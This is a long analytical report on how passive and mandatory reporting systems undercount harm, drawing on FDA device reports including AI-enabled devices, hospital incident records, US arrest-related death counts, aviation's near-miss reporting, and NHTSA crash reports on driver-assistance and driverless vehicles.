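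Twelve thousand is small beside the millions of reports in MAUDE, but the errors could matter for an individual device if they were concentrated there. The missing descriptions are probably the bigger problem, because they affect over half of the summaries and make it hard to tell what went wrong.

Summaries can also make the number of reports much smaller than the number of events. In extreme cases, a Star Tribune investigation found, the FDA has let companies put thousands of overdue reports into one summary. Healthcare Packaging's *FDA Loophole Lets Med Device Companies Hide Injuries* recounts the investigation.

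### Deaths in the wrong category

A count of deaths in MAUDE can miss reports that describe a patient's death but that the sender filed as an "injury" or a "malfunction". Lalani and colleagues drew attention to such reports in 2021, and MedTech Dive, citing Everhart's paper, says this happens often.

Even a low rate of misfiling would matter, because injury reports far outnumber death reports. Everhart's data contain 13,587 deaths and 1,552,268 injuries. If the patient had died in 1% of the cases filed as injuries, the number of deaths would more than double.

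Some of these choices may be honest. The FDA wants companies to use the "death" category only if the device caused the death or may have done so. Suppose a heart pump stops and its user, who was already gravely ill, dies the same day. A company that blames the illness might report the event as a malfunction and mention the death in the description. Anyone who reads the full text can find the death and question that judgement, but a search of the "death" category would miss the report.

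### The Philips recall

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. Reporters at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica later found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

Black specks in one customer's breathing tube may just come from a dirty machine, but a thousand such complaints suggest that the foam is the cause. Only Philips could see all the complaints, so each one it withheld made the problem harder for anyone else to recognise.

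The number of late reports is a poor measure of how much danger a delay concealed. Philips isn't among the five companies that MedTech Dive names as having the most late reports, even though Everhart's data include the year of the recall. Philips had a few thousand complaints, compared with Becton Dickinson's 150,000.

### AI-enabled devices in MAUDE

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices with AI functions. Most of them help doctors read medical images. Their makers have to use the same reporting system, which grew out of rules for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

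Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on a set of 823 AI devices and found 943. The reports were heavily concentrated, with two products accounting for 63% of them: a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microorganisms (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth that works with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their table, in which the four largest product categories contain 82%.

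These two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may report more conscientiously than the rest. Some of DarioHealth's reports describe mistakes by users, one of whom had loaded expired test strips.

Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events involving 36 devices (5.2% of those it examined). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for 52 of 903 devices (5.8%).

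AI devices may have few reports because they seldom cause harm. Recalls allow a rough check of this, because they are a second list of devices with known problems. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, but Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for only 14 of the 43. For 22 of the 43, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries.

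Someone relying on MAUDE would have had no warning about 29 of the 43 recalled devices. This does not show that MAUDE misses two thirds of dangerous AI devices, since a company can find a bug in its own tests and recall the product before anything reportable happens. Ren and colleagues also searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have overlooked some reports.

The reports that do exist often lack basic facts. None of the 943 that Babic and colleagues studied included the location of the event. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These gaps matter for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

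The categories of death, injury and malfunction also fit the events poorly. Both deaths among the 943 reports involved users of the DarioHealth glucose monitor, and neither of the relatives who called the company blamed the device. When heart-scan software missed a patient's disease, the manufacturer filed an injury report, although it attributed the error to a human analyst after investigating. A system that failed to pass on emergency alerts from heart monitors appears in only two reports, both for malfunctions. A count of deaths and injuries would therefore make the glucose monitor look dangerous and leave out the alert failures.

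Manufacturers can choose from a long list of problem codes, but few suit an AI error. In the FDA's figures for June to October 2026, "Computer Software Problem" appears 10,231 times, and a code meaning that no appropriate term was available appears 13,293 times. A wrong answer from an AI model might also be filed under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which appears 250,506 times and could equally describe a faulty thermometer. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that searching such databases is laborious because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI.

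A more basic problem, which better codes would not solve, is that MAUDE accepts reports about one event at a time, while some AI faults are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a program that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that result alone does not show a malfunction, since the program allowed for a 20% chance of it. But if the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, it is badly wrong. A program that works worse for one ethnic group could go unreported for the same reason.

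Some harms probably also go unreported because no one attributes them to the software. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may later blame the radiologist, and neither of them has much reason to contact the software company. Doctors who find a program useless may stop looking at its output, which is not a reportable event.

Counts of reports about AI devices can also overstate the harm AI causes. Reuters found at least 1,401 such reports from 2021 to October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). At least 115 of these, or 8%, cited software or algorithm problems, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI, since a device that contains an AI model can also have unrelated faults,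 such as a loose cable.

Reuters examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries.

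A twelvefold rise deserves investigation, but it can't settle the dispute. The later period is longer, surgeons may have used the system more often, and lawsuits may have led people to report events they would once have ignored. The FDA has not confirmed the reports and warns that such reports alone can't be used to assign blame.

### Why reports come late or never

Everhart and colleagues offer two explanations for the delays. Companies may knowingly withhold safety information, or they may need time to verify an event and gather details. The need for time could explain many of the reports that took 31 to 180 days. A hospital may be slow to return a broken device, and DarioHealth's files describe customers who never answered the company's questions. But two thirds of the late reports took more than six months, which is a long time for routine checks when the rules require a report as soon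 as the device *may* have contributed to harm.

Deliberate concealment could explain the long delays and the batches, but so could a neglected backlog or a late search of old records like Becton Dickinson's. It's impossible to tell which from the dates alone. Investigators need a company's internal documents to learn who knew what, which the reporters in the Philips case tried to find out.

Workload must play some part in late reporting, since manufacturers send the FDA over 100,000 reports a month. But companies sent most of their reports on time, which Everhart and colleagues take as a sign that the deadline is feasible. The companies with the most late reports are large businesses that could hire more staff to handle complaints.

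Weak enforcement probably matters more, because it lets all the other causes persist. The FDA can seize products or seek criminal prosecution, but Everhart and colleagues argue that it doesn't enforce the deadline enough and that companies may conclude that it tolerates late reports. They recommend warning letters, a public list of the worst offenders and an electronic form that companies can't submit without the date they learned of the event. The form would be the simplest of these to introduce, and it would have given usable dates to many of the 685,094 reports that lacked them.

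The Becton Dickinson case suggests that inspections can bring in a great many missing reports, if the company's account is accurate. But inspections need staff, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA sometimes lacks the staff to make sure companies take critical steps to protect patients, according to KFF Health News' *GAO Report Indicates FDA Rarely Pulls Defective Medical Devices Off Market*. In February 2025 the government laid off about 180 employees at the FDA's device centre, though it later took some of them back. Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts were very likely to fall most heavily on monitoring devices already on the market, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new ones. By October 2026 the centre's leaders were focusing on hiring again, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

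Stricter enforcement could also backfire if it punished only lateness. A company that finds an old, unreported event in its files can report it and admit to missing the deadline, or keep quiet and hope no inspector looks. Heavier fines for late reports make keeping quiet more tempting, unless the fine for hiding an event is heavier still and there is a real chance of getting caught.

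## Hospitals, police and aviation: what other ways of collecting reports bring in

A device maker usually learns of an injury from a patient or a nurse, so it is unlikely to hear about harm that hospital staff never write down. US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, must track the harm their care causes and analyse why it happens. They mostly rely on incident reporting systems, in which a nurse or doctor fills in a form after seeing a patient harmed. This is passive reporting, even though the staff who see the harm work in the same building as the people who need to know about it.

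### Checking hospitals' reports against patients' charts

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, has twice compared hospitals' incident records with patients' charts. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started from a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the charts for signs of trouble, such as a diagnosis the patient did not have on admission. Doctors then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. In 128 of them the harm was serious, such as a longer stay, permanent damage or death. The other 174 events required treatment but caused no lasting harm.

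HHS OIG then sent each hospital the patient's name and a description of the event, and asked whether the event was in any of its reporting systems. Hospitals replied about 293 events and had recorded 40 of them, or 14%. The rate was no better for the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, of which staff had reported only two. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

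The 14% could be too low, because HHS OIG asked about two-year-old events and some hospitals may have lost the paperwork or chosen not to hand it over. It could also be too high, because charts leave out some harm.

For every event missing from their records, hospital administrators suggested why staff had not reported it:

| Outcome or reason | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
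| Staff usually report this kind of event, but did not this time | 25% |
| Nobody could see an error | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff quickly put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
| It happens often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
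| No reason given | 2% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

These are managers' guesses about other people's thinking, but they fit the pattern of what staff reported. In the sample, staff reported every patient who fell but only one of 17 events involving a catheter, such as an infection. Falls are sudden and easy to notice, and hospitals train staff to report them, while catheter infections develop over days without anyone in particular seeming to have caused them. Some administrators worried that such gaps in reporting draw money towards preventing falls and away from harder problems such as blood clots.

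If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the reporting rate would have risen only to 38%. Reminders and shorter forms could help staff report more of those events, but most of the missing events were ones that staff did not think they were supposed to report.

### The 2025 follow-up

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, and in 2023 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, but hospitals may not have captured all of the other half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the missed share as 49% and says HHS OIG could not tell either way for another 16%. Hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of the 266 events,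 or 35%, so the true reporting rate for these events is between 35% and 51%.

Even 35% is far better than 14%, though the two studies measured slightly different things. The newer one counted any event recorded in "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". The older one also accepted some specialised logs, such as infection logs, but it asked only about incident reporting. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals had most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from hospitals actively searching for events rather than from staff reporting more of them.

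Harm itself hardly changed over the decade. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), a companion memo by HHS OIG's deputy inspector general, gives the share of patients harmed as 27% in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Reviewers found about 39 events per 100 patients in both years. At the reporting rates above, hospitals would have recorded about five events per 100 patients in 2008 and at least 14 in 2018. Judged by those records alone, harm would have appeared to more than double.

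The reasons for not recording an event shifted as well. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because they were known complications of the treatment. In another 20%, staff could not separate the event from the patient's illness, TechTarget reported. Only 8% were events that hospitals said their systems should have caught, compared with about 29% for the comparable group in 2008. The question may have been worded differently in the two studies, but forgetfulness and lack of time now seem to explain less of the gap, and narrow definitions of harm more.

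HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions, and the agencies accepted this. It also recommended that hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, neither agreed nor disagreed with this second recommendation, and had not carried it out when HHS OIG closed it in November 2025.

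### From the hospital to the government

Hospitals report few of the events they record to government agencies. About half the states require hospitals to report certain serious harms, and CMS requires reports of some infections. Maxwell found that 15 of the 94 recorded events met one or both requirements and that hospitals had reported five of them. Of the eight events that states required hospitals to report, hospitals had reported one. Four of the other seven involved death or permanent harm. In one fatal case, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery, and the hospital could not say whether it had reported the case to the state.

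Five out of 15 overstates how complete the official systems are, because Maxwell examined only events that hospitals had recorded. Some of the events that hospitals missed presumably fell under the same rules. HHS OIG checked all 293 events in the 2008 sample. States required reports of 35 of them and received three.

Some of the failures were disputes about definitions. One hospital did not report a gut infection with the bacterium *C. diff* because staff believed that the patient had arrived with it. HHS OIG's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission, which made it the hospital's responsibility. Such disputes can lower the count without anyone lying, because the hospital makes the first judgement in doubtful cases and has a reason to decide that it was not responsible.

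### Deaths during arrest

The US government also relied on local organisations' own reports when it began counting deaths during arrests. Congress passed the Death in Custody Reporting Act in 2000, and in 2003 the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the Justice Department's statistical agency, started a national count. It was meant to include every death during an arrest or attempted arrest by state or local police, whether from a shooting, a suicide, an accident or a heart attack.

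Most states had a coordinator who gathered cases and sent them to BJS. Participation was voluntary, and as of 2009 seven states and the District of Columbia had never taken part. Michael Planty, a former BJS deputy director, recalled lawyers for police departments calling to ask "do we have to?", according to The Marshall Project's *Why Doesn’t the U.S. Government Know How Many People Die in Custody?* (2025).

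BJS recorded 4,813 deaths from 2003 to 2009. It classed 2,931 of them as homicides by police, a term that covers any killing by an officer, justified or not. Banks, Couzens and Planty, in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, a 2015 report, estimated how many of these homicides BJS had missed. They used capture-recapture, with the FBI's separate list of justifiable homicides by police as the second list. Over eight years (2003 to 2009, and 2011), the numbers were:

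- BJS's list: 3,620 homicides
- the FBI's list: 3,385
- on either list: 5,324
- on both lists, by subtraction: 3,620 + 3,385 − 5,324 = 1,681

The simple formula gives (3,620 × 3,385) / 1,681 ≈ 7,290. The two lists were not independent, because some state coordinators got their cases through the same channels as the FBI. Banks and colleagues adjusted for this and other problems and estimated 7,427. By that estimate, BJS had recorded 49% of police homicides and the FBI 46%, and 28% were on neither list.

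The figure of 7,427 is the low estimate, because it assumes that police agencies which reported to neither list had no such deaths. If those agencies killed people at the same rate as the others, the total would be 9,937 and the share BJS counted would fall to 36%. The true total is probably between the two. Many of those agencies may have been small departments where these deaths are rare, but it is hard to believe that none of them had any.

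### Searching the news first

BJS already had some indication that online searches could improve its count. By 2009 its staff had begun to look for deaths through web searches and news alerts, and they sent what they found to the state coordinators to check. The number of homicides by police on the list rose from an average of 406 a year to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011. Banks and colleagues estimated the list's coverage in 2011 at 69%.

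BJS suspended the count in 2014 and tested a new method the following year. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*, by Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, describes the search. News alerts looked for words such as "shot", "Taser" or "overdose" near words such as "police" or "custody". Over about a year, software sorted more than 2 million articles, and people read the roughly 250,000 that looked most promising. The designers gave extra weight to deaths that few articles mentioned, so that the software would not learn to find only widely covered cases. This mattered because 18% of the possible deaths each appeared in only one article.

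Staff also checked their list against those kept by newspapers and volunteers. They then wrote to the police agency and the medical examiner or coroner responsible for each death to confirm it and ask about any others. To find deaths that had not made the news, they surveyed another 498 police agencies that had no deaths on the list.

The final results, in Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019), cover June to August 2015. The media search produced 388 possible deaths, of which 376 met the definition. Agencies supplied another 48, which made a total of 424. The contribution of the news depended heavily on how the person had died:

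| Manner of death | Total | Found first in the media | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 268 | 267 | 99.6% |
| Suicide | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| Accident | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Natural causes | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Undetermined, or still under investigation | 25 | 19 | 76% |

The agencies added only one killing by police but nearly half of the accidental deaths. A count based only on the news would have included almost all the killings by police but missed many other deaths, so homicides would have looked like a larger share of the total than they were.

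Asking agencies for confirmation also corrected mistakes in the media list. In an early round, two people listed as dead turned out to be alive. But an official denial was weak evidence that a case did not belong on the list. Of the 62 deaths found in the media that at least one agency denied, BJS concluded that 56 met the definition. Sometimes another agency had confirmed the death, and in other cases the police had decided that a suicide in front of officers did not count.

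The old system had recorded about 690 deaths of all kinds a year, while Banks and colleagues estimated about 1,900 for the year from June 2015. The 268 homicides in three months are equivalent to about 1,070 a year, compared with the old average of 406. Part of the difference could be a real increase, or a summer with more homicides than usual. But 1,070 falls within the range of 928 to 1,242 a year that BJS had already estimated for the earlier period, so better collection can explain nearly all of the difference.

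The new total was probably still a little low. BJS found five more deaths when it surveyed agencies with no death in the news, but it did not scale that number up to cover the thousands of small departments it had not surveyed. Any deaths missing for this reason are likely to be accidents and suicides, because the press missed few homicides.

### What became of the police count

BJS never put the method into regular use. The Marshall Project reports that the first Trump administration dropped the plan, arguing that it would overburden police agencies. Around the same time, BJS lost the programme because of an attempt to strengthen the law. A new version of the Death in Custody Reporting Act had let the Justice Department withhold up to 10% of one of a state's main criminal justice grants if the state failed to report. By law, BJS may collect data only for statistics and research. The department's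 lawyers decided that BJS therefore could not collect data that might trigger a penalty, so the department moved the work to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which hands out grants. BJS kept only the data collection on deaths that involve federal agencies, and published a seventh report on them in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases Federal Deaths in Custody and During Arrest Statistics* (2026).

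The grant-making agency went back to waiting for states to pass on what local police and jails told them. In late 2024 The Marshall Project, a non-profit newsroom, downloaded 25,393 individual records for the four years to September 2023, which the agency had left exposed on its website. Reporters checked the records for 1,847 people known to have died in custody and could not find 681 of them. They had gathered the names mainly from three states with good independent records, so the missing share does not apply to the whole country.

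BJS's records for 2015 to 2019 included 92% of the names on a university's list of deaths in Louisiana, Alabama and South Carolina, but its newer records included only 62%, according to a methods note by The Marshall Project (2025). (Its main article gives the older figure as 96%.) Most of the people on the list died in prisons and jails, and BJS had always recorded such deaths better than deaths during arrests.

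A Senate subcommittee found 649 arrest-related deaths in a civil rights group's public database that were missing from federal records for the 2021 fiscal year, according to NCJA, an association of state criminal justice agencies. The subcommittee also found 341 prison deaths on state websites that the federal records had missed.

Many of the existing records contain little detail. Reporters judged that 77% of a random sample did not meet the department's own minimum standard for describing a death. George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, is listed under "homicide". In these records that category means a killing by another civilian, so a count of deaths from police force would leave him out.

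The threat of a penalty did not prevent any of this. As of August 2025, the department had never imposed it. The penalty is also poorly targeted, because the state loses the money but the local sheriff or police chief has to do the reporting, as former BJS director Jeffrey Sedgwick pointed out. GAO's *Deaths in Custody*, a review by Congress's auditors, found in 2022 that the department had not determined which states were complying. The department issued guidelines for doing so in December 2023.

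The penalty came in at the same time as a less experienced agency and the loss of the media search, and the pandemic began a few months later, so we can't conclude that penalties make reporting worse. But a penalty that nobody enforces is a poor replacement for staff who look for cases themselves.

### Near misses in aviation

Hospitals and police were supposed to report harm that had already happened, but aviation's best-known reporting system, which some people want to copy for AI, mainly collects reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

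It grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles, near Washington, hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United told its own pilots, but there was no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

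The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form describing what happened. Analysts at ASRS, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date. If the hazard seems urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a database that anyone can search.

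The date stamp matters because a pilot who breaks a rule by accident is protected from penalties if they send in a report within ten days. The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This safe harbour does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

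ASRS has received more than 2 million reports, and in recent years about 100,000 a year, but these warnings are of little use if nobody acts on them. A 1993 report described an airline crew at Lexington, Kentucky, who had lined up on the wrong runway before they and the control tower noticed the mistake. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from that same runway, which was too short for it, and 49 of the 50 people on board died.

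### Why the reports cannot give rates

ASRS reports give, at best, a lower bound on how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has a much stronger reason to seek the protection that reporting offers if the controller remarks on the mistake than if nobody notices it. Many reports also arrive through airlines' own safety programmes, so the total can rise simply because another airline has joined. NASA warns users of the database about this.

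This is not a serious defect for ASRS's purpose, because learning from near misses may require only one good description of each hazard. A single account from the United crew, sent to every airline in October 1974, might have saved the TWA flight. A system for counting harms would have to find nearly all of them, or at least a known share.

The two aims can also conflict. Removing names and flight details encourages pilots to be frank, but it makes it hard for a researcher to match a report with an entry on another list. Without that matching, most tests that can reveal an undercount are ruled out. A database that leaves out accidents would also be useless as a record of deaths.

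Counting near misses requires automatic records. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, examined data on earlier flights and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period, or about 62 for each such encounter. The count didn't depend on pilots deciding to report, and the number of flights provides a measure of exposure, which ASRS lacks. But these data, too, existed before the crash, and helicopters were still using the route when it happened.

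### How much of aviation's safety record is due to reporting

Flying on a US airline is far safer than it was in 1974. The fall in deaths is real, since airline crashes are about the hardest harm to undercount. A crash leaves wreckage, the airline has a list of everyone on board, and relatives and reporters ask questions within hours. The operator must also notify the NTSB at once.

The NTSB has been independent of the FAA since 1975, so it can blame the regulator as well as the airline or the pilots. It examines wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance files, then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or make the FAA follow its advice. The NTSB could do this work without any voluntary reports from pilots, so the reliability of the death toll is not evidence in favour of ASRS.

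It is harder to judge whether ASRS helped bring the toll down. The Dulles crash also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Crashes of that kind became much rarer, but the device and the reporting system arrived within about two years of each other. Every US airline got both, so there is no group of similar airlines without ASRS to compare with. Engines, flight simulators and collision-warning equipment also improved over the same decades. The reports quite plausibly prevented some crashes, because they bring in details that pilots would otherwise keep to themselves, but nobody can say how many.

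Hospitals also adopted incident reporting, which an influential Institute of Medicine report had urged in 1999, yet about a quarter of Medicare patients still came to harm in 2018. Fierce Healthcare reports that of 48 recorded events on which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. By contrast, investigators from outside the airline examine every airline crash. Hospital patients are already ill, which makes harm harder to recognise and prevent, so the comparison can't show how much investigation matters. But it suggests that aviation's reporting forms would achieve much less without the investigators.

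## Crashes of automated vehicles: a mandatory reporting system for AI

Flight data show how close two aircraft came whether or not either pilot files a report. Many new cars record similar data and send it to the manufacturer. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes of vehicles that partly or wholly drive themselves, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). This rule, the Standing General Order, has been in force for more than five years.

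### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of system. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in Waymo's driverless robotaxis, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The order requires reports from the carmakers, suppliers and fleet operators that NHTSA names in it, currently 106 of them, but not from car owners or dealers.

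A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window catches cases in which the car steers into trouble and the driver takes over just before the collision. The other criteria depend on the outcome. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Outcome | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
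| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even unverified allegations.

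The rules used to be stricter. The original order gave companies one day to report serious crashes (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). A 2023 amendment added reports, due within five days, for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, lengthened the deadlines, introduced the $1,000 threshold and usually lets one company report for all those involved. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this version for exempting some crashes and doing little about underreporting. A fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new thresholds alone.

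In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form for now and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The government is also working on safety requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### How detection drives the count

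Companies have to report only the crashes they know about, and some know about far more crashes than others. Automated driving systems usually record a crash in detail and transmit the data. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. Some of these cars send a message as soon as an airbag goes off. With others, the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

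Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One receives data on 90% of them and files 900 reports. The other relies on complaints, learns of only 10% and files 100. The first company's cars would appear nine times as dangerous as the second's. For this reason, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against comparing companies.

The problem matters most for Tesla. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year from 43 companies, or roughly 310 a month, so Tesla may well account for most of them. Much of Tesla's total could be explained by how much data its cars transmit or how heavily its customers use the system, so the count cannot show whether that system is more dangerous than a rival's.

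Even Tesla's automatic reporting can miss crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Telemetry may therefore be least reliable for the most violent crashes, though the police and the press are most likely to notice those.

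The order gives companies a reason not to look for crashes, because a company that collects less data has fewer crashes to report and the order does not require it to collect more. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a company able to monitor its vehicles should have a duty to identify crashes as well as report them. NHTSA left the definition of notice unchanged, noting that it already covers information from any source. But the definition covers only information that reaches the company.

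Anyone who counts rows in the published files will also count some crashes more than once, because each row is a report and one crash can produce several. Companies file updates, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA adds an identifier to link these reports, but the link can fail when a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA can refuse these requests. Markey and Blumenthal say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. NHTSA staff still see the full reports, but outsiders often cannot tell what went wrong or whether a new software version has made a certain kind of crash more common. The public files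 also give only the month of each crash and leave out part of each vehicle's identification number, which protects people's privacy but makes it harder to check the list against police records.

### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of the company's reports described crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. NHTSA (2025) said Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Some medical device makers submitted old injury reports in a similar way. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

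NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) suggests that Tesla's crash reporting went wrong in more than one way. Some of Tesla's datasets had not been feeding into its crash reporting, and communication modules in some cars may have malfunctioned. Tesla had begun searching its older data for crashes it had missed, and NHTSA asked whether that search was finished. NHTSA also listed 123 reports that may have been late and asked when Tesla first learned of each crash.

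A fault like this lowers the number of reports while it lasts, then raises the number when the company files the backlog. Grouping reports by crash date removes the false surge, but recent months will still look safer than they were until the backlog is cleared.

NHTSA also cited an article in The Independent when it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver rather than its self-driving technology. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found unreported deaths in much the same way, by checking agencies' reports against the news.

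Tesla sent its first response in November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, including its process for identifying crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome.

The law allows a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as late and as one series, Tesla's fine would reach the maximum once the reports averaged 41 days late, and further delay would not increase it.

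### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. Waymo publishes its own mileage, which allows a comparison with human drivers. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had.

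Waymo counts crashes of its cars with no human driver, whoever was at fault. It then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. An earlier version of the analysis used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways (Waymo). The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo, and the approximate numbers of crashes follow from them by arithmetic:

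| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

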